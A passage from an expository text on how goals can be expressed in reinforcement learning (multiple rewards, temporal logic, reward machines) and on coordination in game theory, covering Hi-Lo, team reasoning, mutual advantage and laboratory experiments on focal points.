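In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further than the reward hypothesis and argued that maximising reward is enough to explain intelligence. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that agents usually have several conflicting aims and should receive a separate reward for each. Vamplew and colleagues agree with Silver and his co-authors that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of aims, but point out that some reasonable compromises are not optimal under any weighting.

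For example, suppose two friends choose between three routines, which give them (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) enjoyable hours a month. Any weighted average of their hours gives the third routine 4 and one of the others at least 5. Yet the third is the only one that both are likely to accept, and Vamplew and colleagues argue that lasting cooperation depends on finding a compromise acceptable to everyone. (If the friends could alternate between the first two routines, they would get 5 hours each and wouldn't need the third.)

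Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. If a criterion ranks policies by their values on several rewards, a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if some linear weighting of those values does. Except in trivial cases, this excludes strict priority, maximising the worst result and counting how many targets a policy meets. They also show that replacing one Markov reward with another can't make an agent averse to risk. If the discount factor γ is at least 0.5 and two rewards rank all possible trajectories the same way, their totals differ only in scale and by a constant.

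Two separate rewards could represent the driver's goal, one counting the days he keeps left and the other the days he keeps right. A policy's value is then the larger of the two discounted totals. With γ = 0.9, LL and RR each score 10, while the mixed policies score about 5.3. Each reward is Markov, and the preference for keeping to one side comes only from taking the larger total.

Silver and colleagues considered multi-objective methods too specialised and preferred a general solution that would also cover special cases. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a single reward is the special case, in which the number of rewards is one. Bowling and colleagues accept that several rewards can express more than one can, but note that using them always means giving up at least one of their five axioms. That is a strong reply to someone who accepts all five, but it has little force in the driver's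 case, where the axiom about time is in dispute.

They give a similar answer about risk. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation enough, it will choose whichever number it didn't receive, so that the total is always 1. No policy that ignores the first number can do this. The goal violates the fifth axiom, and recording the past in the state is again the remedy.

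In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) conclude from the theorem that anyone who writes down a Markov reward commits the agent to all five axioms, whether or not they suit the goal. Completeness worries them most, because some philosophers think that values such as happiness and justice cannot be compared. They want researchers to consider other ways of expressing goals, but they don't propose abandoning rewards, which they credit with much of the field's success.

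### Goals in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic is one such language. Its formulas combine statements about single steps using "not", "and", "or" and "implies", together with the operators "next", "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until". A formula is true or false of an entire infinite trajectory, and the agent maximises the probability that it is true. If *l* means "the driver keeps left", his goal is

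$$\Box\, l \;\lor\; \Box\, \neg l,$$

or "always left, or always not left". This extends the formulas of Boolean games to choices over time. LL and RR make the formula true, and the mixed policies make it false.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying goals. One method counts as expressing another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The paper determines whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs, and finds that temporal logic, reward machines and several other methods can each express rankings that the rest cannot.

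For instance, temporal logic can't rank three deterministic policies strictly from best to worst in an environment without chance, because each policy makes the formula either true or false. So it can't express the goal of a driver who wants to be consistent but would rather be consistent on the left. A reward machine can, by adding a bonus of 0.1 for each day on the left to the reward of 1 for matching the previous day:

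| What the driver wants | Markov reward on the two roads | Temporal logic | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same side, whichever it is | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same side, but preferably left | No | No | Yes |

Temporal logic can express strict requirements that reward machines cannot. Suppose the driver means to keep left but strays to the right with probability 0.001 each day, independently. Over an infinite number of days he is certain to stray, so the formula is true with probability 0. If the daily probability were 0, the formula would be true with probability 1. A reward machine with discounted rewards can't produce this jump, because a very small change in a policy always has a very small effect on its value. If the driver is rewarded for matching the previous day's choice, occasional lapses lower his value only from 9 to about 8.98. The formula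 suits someone for whom a single lapse ruins everything, but most people who want to be consistent would probably prefer the reward machine's valuation.

Some goals cannot be expressed by giving each trajectory a number and taking the average. Subramani and colleagues give the example of wanting something to happen with at least a certain probability, without caring how far the probability exceeds that threshold. If a meeting gets a higher number than a missed meeting, raising the chance of meeting from 0.6 to 0.9 always raises the average. Expressing indifference between the two probabilities requires applying a further function to the average.

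The most expressive methods are probably too hard to optimise in practice, although Subramani and colleagues didn't study this systematically. They also considered only policies that depend on the current state, so some of the comparisons might differ for agents with memory.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares a reward function to a sentence and the preferences it expresses to the sentence's meaning. Two reward functions have the same meaning if they rank policies the same way, even if their numbers differ. The choice between them can still matter in practice. For example, Markov rewards allow dynamic programming, a fast method that computes each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it.

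Abel and Ho also consider how goals combine. A rat may know the best route to a large piece of cheese and a small blue one, and the best route to the large piece and a small pink one, but averaging the two routes may lead it past both small pieces. It has to combine the goals first and then plan a new route. The driver example shows that the goals themselves can be hard to combine. "Always left" has a reward of 1 for each day on the left, and "always right" has a reward of 1 for each day on the right. Adding the two rewards gives 1 every day whatever the driver does, so all four policies become equally good. Temporal logic can join the two goals with "or".

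## Why shared payoffs do not tell players how to coordinate

The driver with two private roads can solve his problem by picking a side and remembering it. Two people who can't communicate can't solve theirs this way, even if they agree completely on which result is best.

The standard example is the game called Hi-Lo. Suppose the strangers in New York both prefer Grand Central, so that a meeting there is worth 2 to each of them. A meeting at the Empire State Building is worth 1, and missing each other is worth 0. Going to Grand Central is "High" and going to the Empire State Building is "Low":

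| | Stranger 2: High | Stranger 2: Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Stranger 1: High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Stranger 1: Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two places were interchangeable in the original New York game, but here they are not. Most people find it obvious that both strangers should choose High, and in experiments the great majority do. Yet Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, call Hi-Lo a fundamental problem for game theory, because no valid argument from the players' rationality shows that they ought to choose High.

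### What a rational player can conclude

Let *p* be the probability, in one stranger's opinion, that the other will choose High. Choosing High then has an expected payoff of 2*p*, and choosing Low has an expected payoff of 1 − *p*. High is better only if

$$2p > 1 - p, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

A stranger who puts *p* at 0.2 expects 0.4 from High and 0.8 from Low, and so should choose Low. Both strangers choosing High is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both choosing Low. In a third equilibrium, each chooses High with probability 1/3 and gets 2/3 on average, which is less than each would get if both chose High or both chose Low.

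The choice therefore depends on what each stranger should expect. The case against deriving High from rationality has four premises:

1. A rational player chooses a move with the highest expected payoff, given his or her beliefs about the other player's move.
2. Both players are rational and know the payoffs. This is common knowledge, meaning that each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.
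3. The players know nothing else that bears on the choice, such as a local custom or how earlier games went.
4. These facts do not imply that either player expects High with a probability above 1/3.

It follows that a rational player need not choose High.

People tend to doubt the last premise. Karpus and Radzvilas (2017), in *Team Reasoning and a Measure of Mutual Advantage in Games*, remark that it would be odd to expect a rational person to choose Low. But two strangers could each be certain that the other will choose Low, that the other expects the same of them, and so on. Each then makes the best choice given these beliefs, the beliefs turn out to be true, and it can be common knowledge that both are rational. They meet at the Empire State Building without either making a mistake. One consistent case like this is enough to prove that High doesn't follow.

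These strangers have no grounds for expecting Low, but best-reply reasoning gives them no grounds for expecting High either. Stranger 1 has a reason to choose High if stranger 2 will choose it, and stranger 2 has a reason to choose it if she expects stranger 1 to. However far they continue this reasoning, they never reach an unconditional reason to choose High.

Each stranger chooses only their own destination, so neither can choose between meeting at Grand Central and meeting at the Empire State Building. If stranger 2 is on her way to the Empire State Building, stranger 1 won't redirect her by going to Grand Central. This undermines the argument that two rational people in the same position must choose alike, which leaves only the two meetings, and should therefore choose the better one, at Grand Central. The argument also assumes that reason singles out one move, which is the point in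 dispute.

Anyone who still thinks High is the rational choice must give up one of the other premises or change the payoffs. It is easy to drop the assumption that the players know nothing else. For example, if everyone in New York meets under the clock at Grand Central, a stranger who knows this should go there. But the custom would work just as well if Grand Central were the worse place, so it doesn't explain why the higher payoff seems to matter.

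### Changing the payoffs

Economists often explain cooperation with payoff transformation, which replaces the players' selfish payoffs with ones that include other motives, such as altruism or a dislike of inequality. They usually apply it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

In an example of Gold and Sugden's, both players get 8 if they cooperate and 6 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 0. Now suppose that each player wants to maximise the pair's average payoff:

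| | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: cooperate** | 8, 8 | 5, 5 |
| **Player 1: defect** | 5, 5 | 6, 6 |

Defecting is no longer always better, but cooperating is the best reply only to a player who cooperates with a probability above 1/4. Concern for the group has turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a variant of Hi-Lo. With other payoffs, the same concern makes cooperating better whatever the other player does. For example, if each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player 1, the average payoff is 3 when both cooperate, 2.5 when one does and 2 when neither does. Petersson (2016) discusses both possibilities in *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality*, using the economist Michael Bacharach's term "team benefactor" for an individual who wants what is best for the group.

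In Hi-Lo, the strangers' interests already coincide, so these motives change little. Averaging the payoffs leaves them unchanged. If each stranger adds the other's payoff to his or her own, every number doubles, but the threshold stays at 1/3. A dislike of inequality makes no difference, because the two always get the same amount. Gold and Sugden also consider the economist Matthew Rabin's theory, in which people repay kindness with kindness. When both strangers choose Low, each already gives the other the highest payoff the other's choice allows, so neither has a reason to switch.

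To rule out a meeting at the Empire State Building, a transformation of the payoffs has to make High the better reply to Low. Assigning −1 to that meeting would do this, and High would then be the better choice whatever the other stranger did. But someone with these payoffs would rather go to Grand Central alone than meet the other person at the less convenient Empire State Building, which isn't what the strangers want.

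There is a more natural transformation that works. It adds a second payoff, equal to the best result for the pair that a stranger's own move still allows. This is 2 for High and 1 for Low, whatever the other does. If the actual payoff has weight γ and the second payoff has weight δ, High is the better reply to Low when

$$2\delta > \gamma + \delta, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \delta > \gamma.$$

This utility function, like judge 3's, depends on the player's move as well as the outcome. So it is too strong to say that no change of payoffs could help. Gold and Sugden claim only that it is hard to see how a payoff transformation could credibly make High the unique solution.

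The credibility of the second payoff is debatable. It ranks waiting alone at Grand Central above a successful meeting at the Empire State Building because the person waiting has done their part. Some people do care about having done their part, but the strangers don't seem to need this motive to find High obvious. Calculating the second payoff also requires working out what the pair could achieve together, which already goes beyond asking what one player should do.

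### Payoff dominance as a principle of rationality

Another response is to add to the definition of rationality. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten use a principle called payoff dominance, under which rational players don't play an equilibrium if another one gives every player more. In Hi-Lo, this leaves only the equilibrium in which both players choose High.

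If both strangers follow the principle and know that the other does too, each expects the other to play High, so High is each one's best reply. But a principle of always playing the worst equilibrium would be self-fulfilling in the same way. The first principle is clearly better for the two strangers together, but each of them can choose only a move, not an equilibrium. For this reason, Martin Hollis and Robert Sugden argued in 1993 that the first principle is rational only for players who think of themselves as a team.

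The principle also leaves out how bad it is to fail to coordinate. Suppose that a stranger who waits alone at Grand Central gets a payoff of −10, while one who waits alone at the Empire State Building still gets 0. Going to Grand Central is then the best reply only if the other stranger will go there with a probability above 11/13, or about 85 per cent. Payoff dominance still selects Grand Central, because meeting there is the better equilibrium for both, but a cautious player might reasonably hesitate.

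### Less sophisticated players

It is easy to explain why players choose High if we drop the assumption that both are fully rational and know it. Suppose one stranger thinks the other is equally likely to go to either place. High is then worth 1 on average and Low is worth 0.5, so he chooses High. Someone who expects the other to reason this way will also choose High, as will someone who expects that of the other, and so on.

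The result depends on where the sequence starts. If the first player expected the other to choose Low with a probability of 0.7, High would be worth 0.6 and Low 0.7, so that player would choose Low, and so would everyone further up the sequence. This is not a serious weakness in an account of what people do, because even odds are a natural starting point for someone with no information, and the first player will choose High whenever the other's chance of choosing High is above 1/3.

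It is less satisfactory as an account of why High is rational, because each player in the sequence believes that the other thinks less deeply. If both players know that they are equally sophisticated, the sequence has no starting point. Gold and Sugden find it unsatisfactory to rely on imperfect rationality to explain behaviour in such a simple game.

### Reasoning as a team

A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do?", finds the best strategy profile for the group, and does their part in it. According to Gold's *Team Reasoning*, Sugden and Bacharach separately developed the theory of team reasoning, motivated by games like Hi-Lo.

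Sugden (2000) opens *Team Preferences* with his family planning a summer holiday. They know that they prefer self-catering accommodation to hotels and hotels to campsites, and that they like walks of about six miles. These shared understandings make it much easier to choose a destination. The preferences belong to the family as a team, but Schönhuber (2020) emphasises in *Sugden's team preferences* that, for Sugden, only individuals reason, even about what is best for the group. In Sugden's view, people are a team only insofar as they think of themselves as belonging to one.

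Gold and Sugden write out the simplest version of the reasoning. Let *U* be the payoff function for the group:

1. I am a member of the group.
2. It is common knowledge in the group that every member identifies with it, meaning that each thinks of the group as a single agent with a single objective.
3. It is common knowledge that every member wants *U* to be as large as possible.
4. It is common knowledge that one profile, *A*, gives a higher *U* than any other.
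5. Therefore I should choose my part of *A*.

For the strangers, *U* can be the payoff that both of them receive. *U* is 2 if both choose High and 1 or 0 otherwise, so each stranger concludes that he or she should choose High. This conclusion is not conditional on the other choosing High, so the endless chain of conditions does not arise.

### Choosing a move and choosing a profile

Team reasoning is still maximisation. An individual maximiser takes the other players' moves in a profile *s* as given and looks for

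$$\arg\max_{x}\, U_i(f(s[i \mapsto x])),$$

where *f* is the outcome rule and *x* ranges over the player's own moves. A team reasoner looks for

$$s^* = \arg\max_{s}\, U(f(s)),$$

where *s* ranges over all strategy profiles, and then plays *s*\*ᵢ.

Replacing the individual's utility function with a fixed-point goal doesn't have the same effect. Suppose each stranger wants to go where the other goes. If both are at the Empire State Building, each accepts their own move, because the other's location is the only fixed point. The same is true at Grand Central, so both meetings are selection equilibria. Adding a lower-priority goal of being at Grand Central wouldn't help, just as a second goal made no difference in the original Battle of the Sexes.

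The difficulty is that a player's context holds the other player's move fixed. When stranger 2 is at the Empire State Building, stranger 1 can reach only a missed meeting or a meeting there. A meeting at Grand Central isn't among the outcomes he compares, so his preference for it can't affect his choice. This applies equally to utility functions and selection functions. A team reasoner compares all four profiles:

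| Rule | Chooses among | Takes as given | Accepts in Hi-Lo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise one's own payoff | One's own moves | The other's move | Going where the other goes |
| Find a fixed point | One's own moves | The other's move | Going where the other goes |
| Reason as a team | Strategy profiles | The outcome rule | Both choosing High |

One can also describe the team by a selection function. Its moves are whole profiles, and its context is the outcome rule itself.

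But team reasoning doesn't determine what each player should do if several profiles are tied for best. If the three judges all want to have voted for the winner and the group's payoff is the number who succeed, AAA and BBB both score 3, so a judge can't use team reasoning to decide which way to vote. The original New York game has the same problem, since both meetings were worth 1.

A team may do better by choosing a unique outcome over one that is tied for best. Karpus and Radzvilas describe a game with three possible meeting places. Meeting at either of the first two is worth 10 to each player, meeting at the third is worth 9, and failing to meet is worth 0. If nothing distinguishes the first two, players who each pick one of them at random will meet half the time and get 5 on average. If both go to the third, they get 9 for certain. But if a star marked one of the better places, the players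 might both go there, or they might disagree about whether to follow the star or the unique payoff. Karpus and Radzvilas therefore prefer to separate the question of which outcomes are best for a team from the question of how its members can coordinate on one.

### When the other player may not be a team reasoner

The simple version assumes that everyone identifies with the group, but Bacharach's theory does not. He thinks people identify with a group when they frame a situation as a problem "for us", which they don't always do. In what he calls circumspect team reasoning, each player is a team reasoner with probability ω, independently of the others. The team reasoners look for the best protocol, a plan that specifies a move for every player, though only those who turn out to be team reasoners will follow it.

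Gold and Sugden analyze the Prisoner's Dilemma, assuming that anyone who is not a team reasoner defects. In their example, the players' average payoff is 8 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does, and 6 if both defect. Team reasoners should then cooperate if ω, the probability that any given player is a team reasoner, is above one half, and defect if it is below.

The same method works for Hi-Lo. Suppose that anyone who isn't a team reasoner chooses Low. If the protocol is for both to choose High, each does so with probability ω, and the expected payoff is

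$$2\omega^2 + (1-\omega)^2.$$

If the protocol is for both players to choose Low, they are certain to meet at the Empire State Building and get 1. A protocol for both to choose High is therefore better only if ω is above 2/3. It yields 1.07 when ω is 0.7 and 0.88 when ω is 0.6. A protocol for one to choose High and the other Low is never best. If the others choose at random instead of always choosing Low, the protocol for both to choose High is best for any ω above zero.

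In this version, players again need expectations about others, but only about how people who aren't team reasoners will choose. Team reasoners don't have to guess one another's choices, because they compare plans that cover all of them.

A circumspect team reasoner may cooperate with someone who will almost certainly take advantage of it. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, the players' average payoff is 3 if both cooperate, 2.5 if only one does and 2 if both defect. One player cooperating alone is therefore better for the pair than both defecting, so a team reasoner should cooperate even if ω is close to zero. This seems wrong to anyone who thinks of a team as people who do their parts on the understanding that others will do theirs.

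In 2003 Sugden proposed a version with this kind of reciprocity, which Gold and Sugden call mutually assured team reasoning. It requires players to have reason to believe that the others identify with the group and reason in this same way. Although the rule refers to itself, it isn't circular. Gold and Sugden compare it to a treaty that countries can ratify early but that binds them only once enough countries have ratified it.

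The assurance might come from a public commitment or from experience, such as knowing that people in a town usually give directions to strangers. Two strangers who meet once and have no such history will find it harder to get this assurance. Without it, they can't use mutually assured team reasoning to decide what to do, so this version of team reasoning fits established practices better than the isolated game in which the problem arose.

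### Acting for a group and acting as a member of it

A team benefactor and a team reasoner may want the same thing for the group. Hakli, Miller and Tuomela (2010), in *Two Kinds of We-Reasoning*, relate Bacharach's theory to Tuomela's similar distinction between the I-mode and the we-mode. A person in the I-mode acts on their own attitudes, which may include a wish to benefit the group, while a person in the we-mode acts as a group member, doing their part in what the group is to do.

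Petersson explains that acting for the group in the I-mode corresponds to being a team benefactor, and the we-mode corresponds to team reasoning. In Hi-Lo, a player in the I-mode asks "What should I do for us?", and the answer still depends on whether the other player will choose High with a probability above 1/3, whereas a player in the we-mode asks "What should we do?", and the answer is that both should choose High.

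Hakli and colleagues think Bacharach's mathematical results support Tuomela's view that the we-mode can't be reduced to the I-mode. They also argue that neither Bacharach's theory nor standard game theory adequately covers how people share information before they decide, and they propose a model with separate stages.

Some philosophers doubt that the distinction is clear enough to support this conclusion. Petersson accepts that team reasoning requires a collective perspective and not just concern for the group, but argues that Tuomela's explicit definitions of the we-mode don't capture that perspective. Miller (2023), in *Joint actions*, questions whether the we-mode can be satisfactorily distinguished from acting for a group in the I-mode. Choosing High in Hi-Lo doesn't show which mode a player is in, because an individual who cares enough about doing their part also chooses High.

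### What a team should maximise

In Hi-Lo the players always get the same payoff, so it is clear which outcome is best for the team. When their payoffs differ, one could add them up, but maximizing the total can mean sacrificing one player for another. Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma each player gets 2 if both cooperate, while player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets 0 if only player 1 defects. The total is higher when player 1 exploits player 2 (5) than when both cooperate (4).

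Adding up the players' utilities also means comparing one person's utility with another's, which the von Neumann and Morgenstern axioms don't justify. In an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation might give each player 2, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Mutual cooperation then has the highest total, 4. Multiplying player 1's payoffs by 3 doesn't change player 1's preferences, but the highest total now comes from player 1 defecting alone, which gives 9 + 0 = 9, compared with 6 + 2 = 8 for mutual cooperation.

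Karpus and Radzvilas propose a measure that doesn't have this problem. For each player *i*, choose a reference payoff and find the highest payoff that the player could get in the game. The player's individual advantage from a profile *s* is the proportion of the distance between them that *s* covers:

$$a_i(s) = \frac{u_i(s) - u_i^{\text{ref}}}{u_i^{\max} - u_i^{\text{ref}}}.$$

The mutual advantage of *s* is the smallest of these numbers,

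$$m(s) = \min_i a_i(s),$$

and the team should maximise it. The profile must also give each player at least as much as he or she could guarantee alone. Rescaling a player's utility doesn't change the result, because it affects the top and bottom of the fraction equally.

Their main example is the game of Chicken, where each player either gives way or holds firm:

| | Player 2: give way | Player 2: hold firm |
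|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: give way** | 4, 4 | 1, 10 |
| **Player 1: hold firm** | 10, 1 | 0, 0 |

Karpus and Radzvilas set the reference payoff at the worst that could happen if both players used best-reply reasoning. This is 0 for each player here, since each might hold firm in the belief that the other will give way. The highest payoff is 10:

| Profile | Player 1's advantage | Player 2's advantage | Mutual advantage |
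|---|---|---|---|
| Both give way | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Only player 1 holds firm | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Only player 2 holds firm | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Both hold firm | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each player can guarantee 1 by giving way, and both get 4 if both give way, so the team should choose that profile. If the players can randomise, they do slightly better by each holding firm with probability 3/14, which gives each of them about 4.32 on average. If the team maximised the sum of the payoffs instead, the two profiles in which only one player gives way would tie at 11, and the players would have to coordinate on one of them. In Hi-Lo, the measure selects High, with a mutual advantage of 100 per cent.

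The measure still compares the players in one respect, because it treats ten per cent of one player's possible gain as equal to ten per cent of the other's. Karpus and Radzvilas reply that this compares each player's progress towards their own best outcome, not their well-being, and that both players can work out the comparison from the game. A stranger with much more at stake might not find this fair, but the payoffs alone don't show whose stakes are higher.

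The result can also depend heavily on the reference payoff. In another of their games, one equilibrium gives the players 10 and 1, and the other gives them 9 and 10. With reference payoffs of 0, the measure selects the second. But player 1 can guarantee a payoff of 9 whatever player 2 does. If we use what each player can guarantee as the reference payoff, the second equilibrium gives player 1 no advantage, and the measure selects the first, even though player 1 gets only 1 more there and player 2 gets 9 less.

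As Karpus and Radzvilas describe Sugden's account, an outcome is mutually beneficial if it gives every player at least what he or she could guarantee alone and requires everyone's participation. In Hi-Lo, both meetings pass this test, so it doesn't select High without a further principle. In Sugden's (2014) *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit*, team members pursue common interests rather than maximise a common utility function, and they can coordinate by following existing practices. This departs further from standard theory than the versions above, but it also means that the payoffs alone need not determine what a team does.

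### Whether to think as a team

Team reasoning leads to High only for players who identify with the team, and its supporters disagree about why people do so. Bacharach regards this identification as a psychological response that people don't choose. He thinks a game is more likely to prompt it if one of the game's equilibria is worse for everyone than some other strategy profile. Hi-Lo and the Prisoner's Dilemma both have this property, but a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma may also notice that the other player could double-cross her, and so see that player as an opponent instead of a partner. Bacharach compares this to the drawing that one can see as a duck or a rabbit.

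On other views, joining a team is something people do. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that people form a group by openly committing themselves to it. If one person asks "Would you like to dance?" and the other agrees, they are committed to dancing together. Two strangers who have no way to communicate can't form a group this way. Susan Hurley, also a philosopher, thinks a rational person should consider which groups could act together in the circumstances and help to form the best one.

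Gold and Sugden point out that ordinary means-end reasoning can't determine whether the agent should be an individual or a team, because one has to know whose objective it is before asking what would best achieve it. If a stranger tries to decide as an individual whether to think as a team, he faces the original problem again. Thinking as a team will lead him to choose High, which is better for him only if the other stranger will choose High with a probability above 1/3.

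Team reasoning explains why High is the right choice for people who already see the game as a shared problem, but it doesn't prove that every rational person must choose High. That is less than some of its supporters want. However, best-reply reasoning also assumes something about who the agent is, and in Hi-Lo it doesn't determine whether to choose High or Low.

Defenders of standard game theory have a different complaint. The economist Ken Binmore calls the argument for cooperating in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". If the payoffs already include everything that matters to the players, neither has reason to choose a move that leaves them worse off whatever the other does. Petersson similarly says that treating the two players as a single agent means analyzing a different game. Gold and Sugden reply that the payoffs describe what each player wants as an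 individual, and that a player who identifies with the pair may have a different objective.

This dispute matters less in Hi-Lo than in the Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken, where a player who expects the other to follow the team's plan could gain by departing from it. In Hi-Lo, a player who stopped reasoning as a team member at the last moment, but still expected the other to choose High, would choose High anyway.

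## Experiments on how people coordinate

In laboratory Hi-Lo games with two options, almost everyone chooses High. This is weaker evidence for team reasoning than it seems, because a player who expects the other to choose at random will also choose High. Testing whether people treat coordination as an individual payoff to maximise or as a joint task requires games in which the two kinds of reasoning lead to different choices.

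### Picking and matching

*The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) compared what people choose freely with what they choose when they have an incentive to match someone else. The comparison matters because people can match without trying. If most people name a rose when asked to name any flower, many pairs will match by accident.

An option has primary salience if many people pick it when the choice has no consequences, and secondary salience if people expect others to pick it. One explanation of focal points builds only on these two ideas. People guess which option others are drawn to, or which option others will guess, and choose that option.

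The other explanation is that people look for a rule that would work if both followed it. Suppose two players have to choose the same city from Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. If both follow the rule "choose a capital", they match one time in four, but if both follow "choose the one that isn't a capital", they always match. Choosing between the two rules is a Hi-Lo game, and a team reasoner chooses the better rule, even if nobody would pick Mannheim for its own sake.

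### Cognitive hierarchy theory

Cognitive hierarchy theory develops the first explanation. It assigns each player to a level:

1. A level-0 player doesn't think about the other player, and picks whatever is salient, or picks at random if nothing is.
2. A level-1 player assumes that the other player is at level 0 and chooses the best reply.
3. A level-2 player expects a mixture of levels 0 and 1 and chooses the best reply to that mixture.
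4. Each higher level does the same with all the levels below it.

In a close variant, level-k theory, players expect everyone else to be exactly one level below them. In both theories, every player above level 0 maximises their own payoff and knows how players at lower levels choose.

This theory and team reasoning predict different choices in the earlier game with three meeting places, worth 10, 10 and 9 to each player. If nothing distinguishes the first two places, a level-0 player goes to each of the three with probability 1/3. A level-1 player expects 10/3 from either of the first two and 3 from the third, so they choose one of the first two.

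Now suppose a level-2 player thinks the other is at level 0 with probability *q* and at level 1 otherwise. The expected payoffs are

$$10\left(\frac{q}{3} + \frac{1-q}{2}\right) \text{ for either of the first two,} \qquad 9\cdot\frac{q}{3} \text{ for the third.}$$

The first is always larger. Higher levels face the same comparison, because only level-0 players ever go to the third place. A team reasoner chooses the third place instead, because a certain 9 is better than an even chance of 10.

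In *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (2017), Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden gave this game to 126 students, with payoffs in euros. Only 13.5 per cent chose the third option, far below the 33 per cent or so expected if they had chosen at random.

An earlier experiment found the reverse. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) tested players in Amsterdam and Nottingham on similar games, such as one with four options worth 10 to each player and a fifth worth 9. In Amsterdam, large majorities chose the 9. In Nottingham, players chose all the options about equally often, which fits neither theory.

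Bardsley and colleagues suspected that the other games in the session caused the difference. In some of those games, all the options were worth the same and only the labels differed. In Amsterdam, the focal points in these games were odd ones out, which may have led players to see the single 9 as a way to coordinate.

### The odd one out

The label games at the two sites also gave different results. When Dutch players guessed what someone else would pick from the list with Mannheim and four capitals, 17 per cent guessed Mannheim. When they had to match, 44 per cent chose it. English players saw Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome, and 51 per cent chose Paris when guessing and 61 per cent when matching, so they mostly followed the popular option and ignored Calais, the odd one out. Bardsley and colleagues concluded that one experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other cognitive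 hierarchy theory.

Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, varied the labels more systematically. Undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, received three cards naming two American presidents and a Chinese city. They shuffled the cards first, so that they couldn't coordinate on the order. Some picked a card freely and then guessed a partner's pick, with $5 for a correct guess. Others got $5 if they and a partner chose the same card. A third group got $5 if they and a partner both chose the card that an earlier participant had judged different from the rest. The table gives the percentage who chose the city:

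| Cards | Picking | Guessing | Matching | Finding the different one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, Pierce, Tianjin | 48 | 46 | 64 | 87 |
| Lincoln, Washington, Shanghai | 40 | 51 | 38 | 92 |
| Lincoln, Washington, Tianjin | 27 | 16 | 22 | 80 |
| Buchanan, Pierce, Shanghai | 71 | 76 | 74 | 94 |

When the options were two obscure presidents and Tianjin, any two of the 75 people trying to match would agree about 47 per cent of the time. When the options were Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai, the 58 people trying to match did no better than chance, although nearly everyone could identify Shanghai as the different card when asked to. Gneezy and Rottenstreich conclude that people reason as a team about which option is distinct when no option is prominent, but choose by salience when some options are.

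The evidence for the second half of this conclusion is mixed. Shanghai was also the most common pick and the most common guess in its set, so a level-1 player who knew how others picked would have chosen it. Both theories predict Shanghai, and the players' failure to coordinate on it counts against both. In the first set, both theories predict Tianjin, so either could explain the 64 per cent. Mannheim is better evidence for team reasoning, because far more people chose it when trying to match than guessed that others would pick it.

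### Small differences in payoffs

Labels lose much of their power when the players' interests differ even slightly, as Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) showed in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*. They asked University of Chicago students to imagine that they and another student could each go to the Sears Tower or to the AT&T Building across the street. Each would get $100 if both went to the same building, and nothing otherwise. Of 60 students, 90 per cent chose the Sears Tower, so two of them paired at random would meet about 82 per cent of the time.

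In the unequal versions, one player gets slightly more at the Sears Tower and the other slightly more at the AT&T Building. Crawford and colleagues' published instructions for one such version use $100 and $110. They found that only 60 per cent of 99 students chose the Sears Tower even when the difference was minute. Two people who each choose it with probability 0.6 choose the same building 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they tossed coins.

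Team reasoning doesn't predict this. The two meetings still give the pair the same total, and the Sears Tower is still the more famous building, so a team that could use the label before should still be able to. Crawford and colleagues explain the result with a level-k model in which level-0 players go where their own payoff is higher and use labels only to break ties. Suppose player 1 gets more at the AT&T Building:

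| Level | Player 1 goes to | Player 2 goes to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AT&T Building | Sears Tower |
| 1 | Sears Tower | AT&T Building |
| 2 | AT&T Building | Sears Tower |

When the payoffs are unequal, each player above level 0 goes where the other player would go if that player were one level lower, so two players at the same level always miss each other. When the payoffs are equal, level-0 players choose by the label, so everyone goes to the Sears Tower.

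The skyscraper payoffs were hypothetical, but Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found a similar contrast when they varied the stakes. Higher stakes made players more likely to coordinate on the salient label when payoffs were equal, but made no difference when payoffs were unequal. In the unequal games, coordination stayed close to what the level-k model predicts.

A conflict of interest doesn't always defeat coordination. Crawford and colleagues also had players choose one of three slices of a pie, with two slices in one colour and the third in another. Team reasoning predicts the odd slice in all four of these games, whose results Faillo and colleagues report (payoffs are in dollars, with player 1's first):

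| Two slices of the same colour | Odd slice | Chose the odd slice |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 5 and 5, 6 | 5, 5 | 90% |
| 10, 5 and 5, 10 | 5, 5 | 83% |
| 6, 5 and 5, 6 | 7, 5 | 29% |
| 6, 7 and 7, 6 | 7, 5 | 7% |

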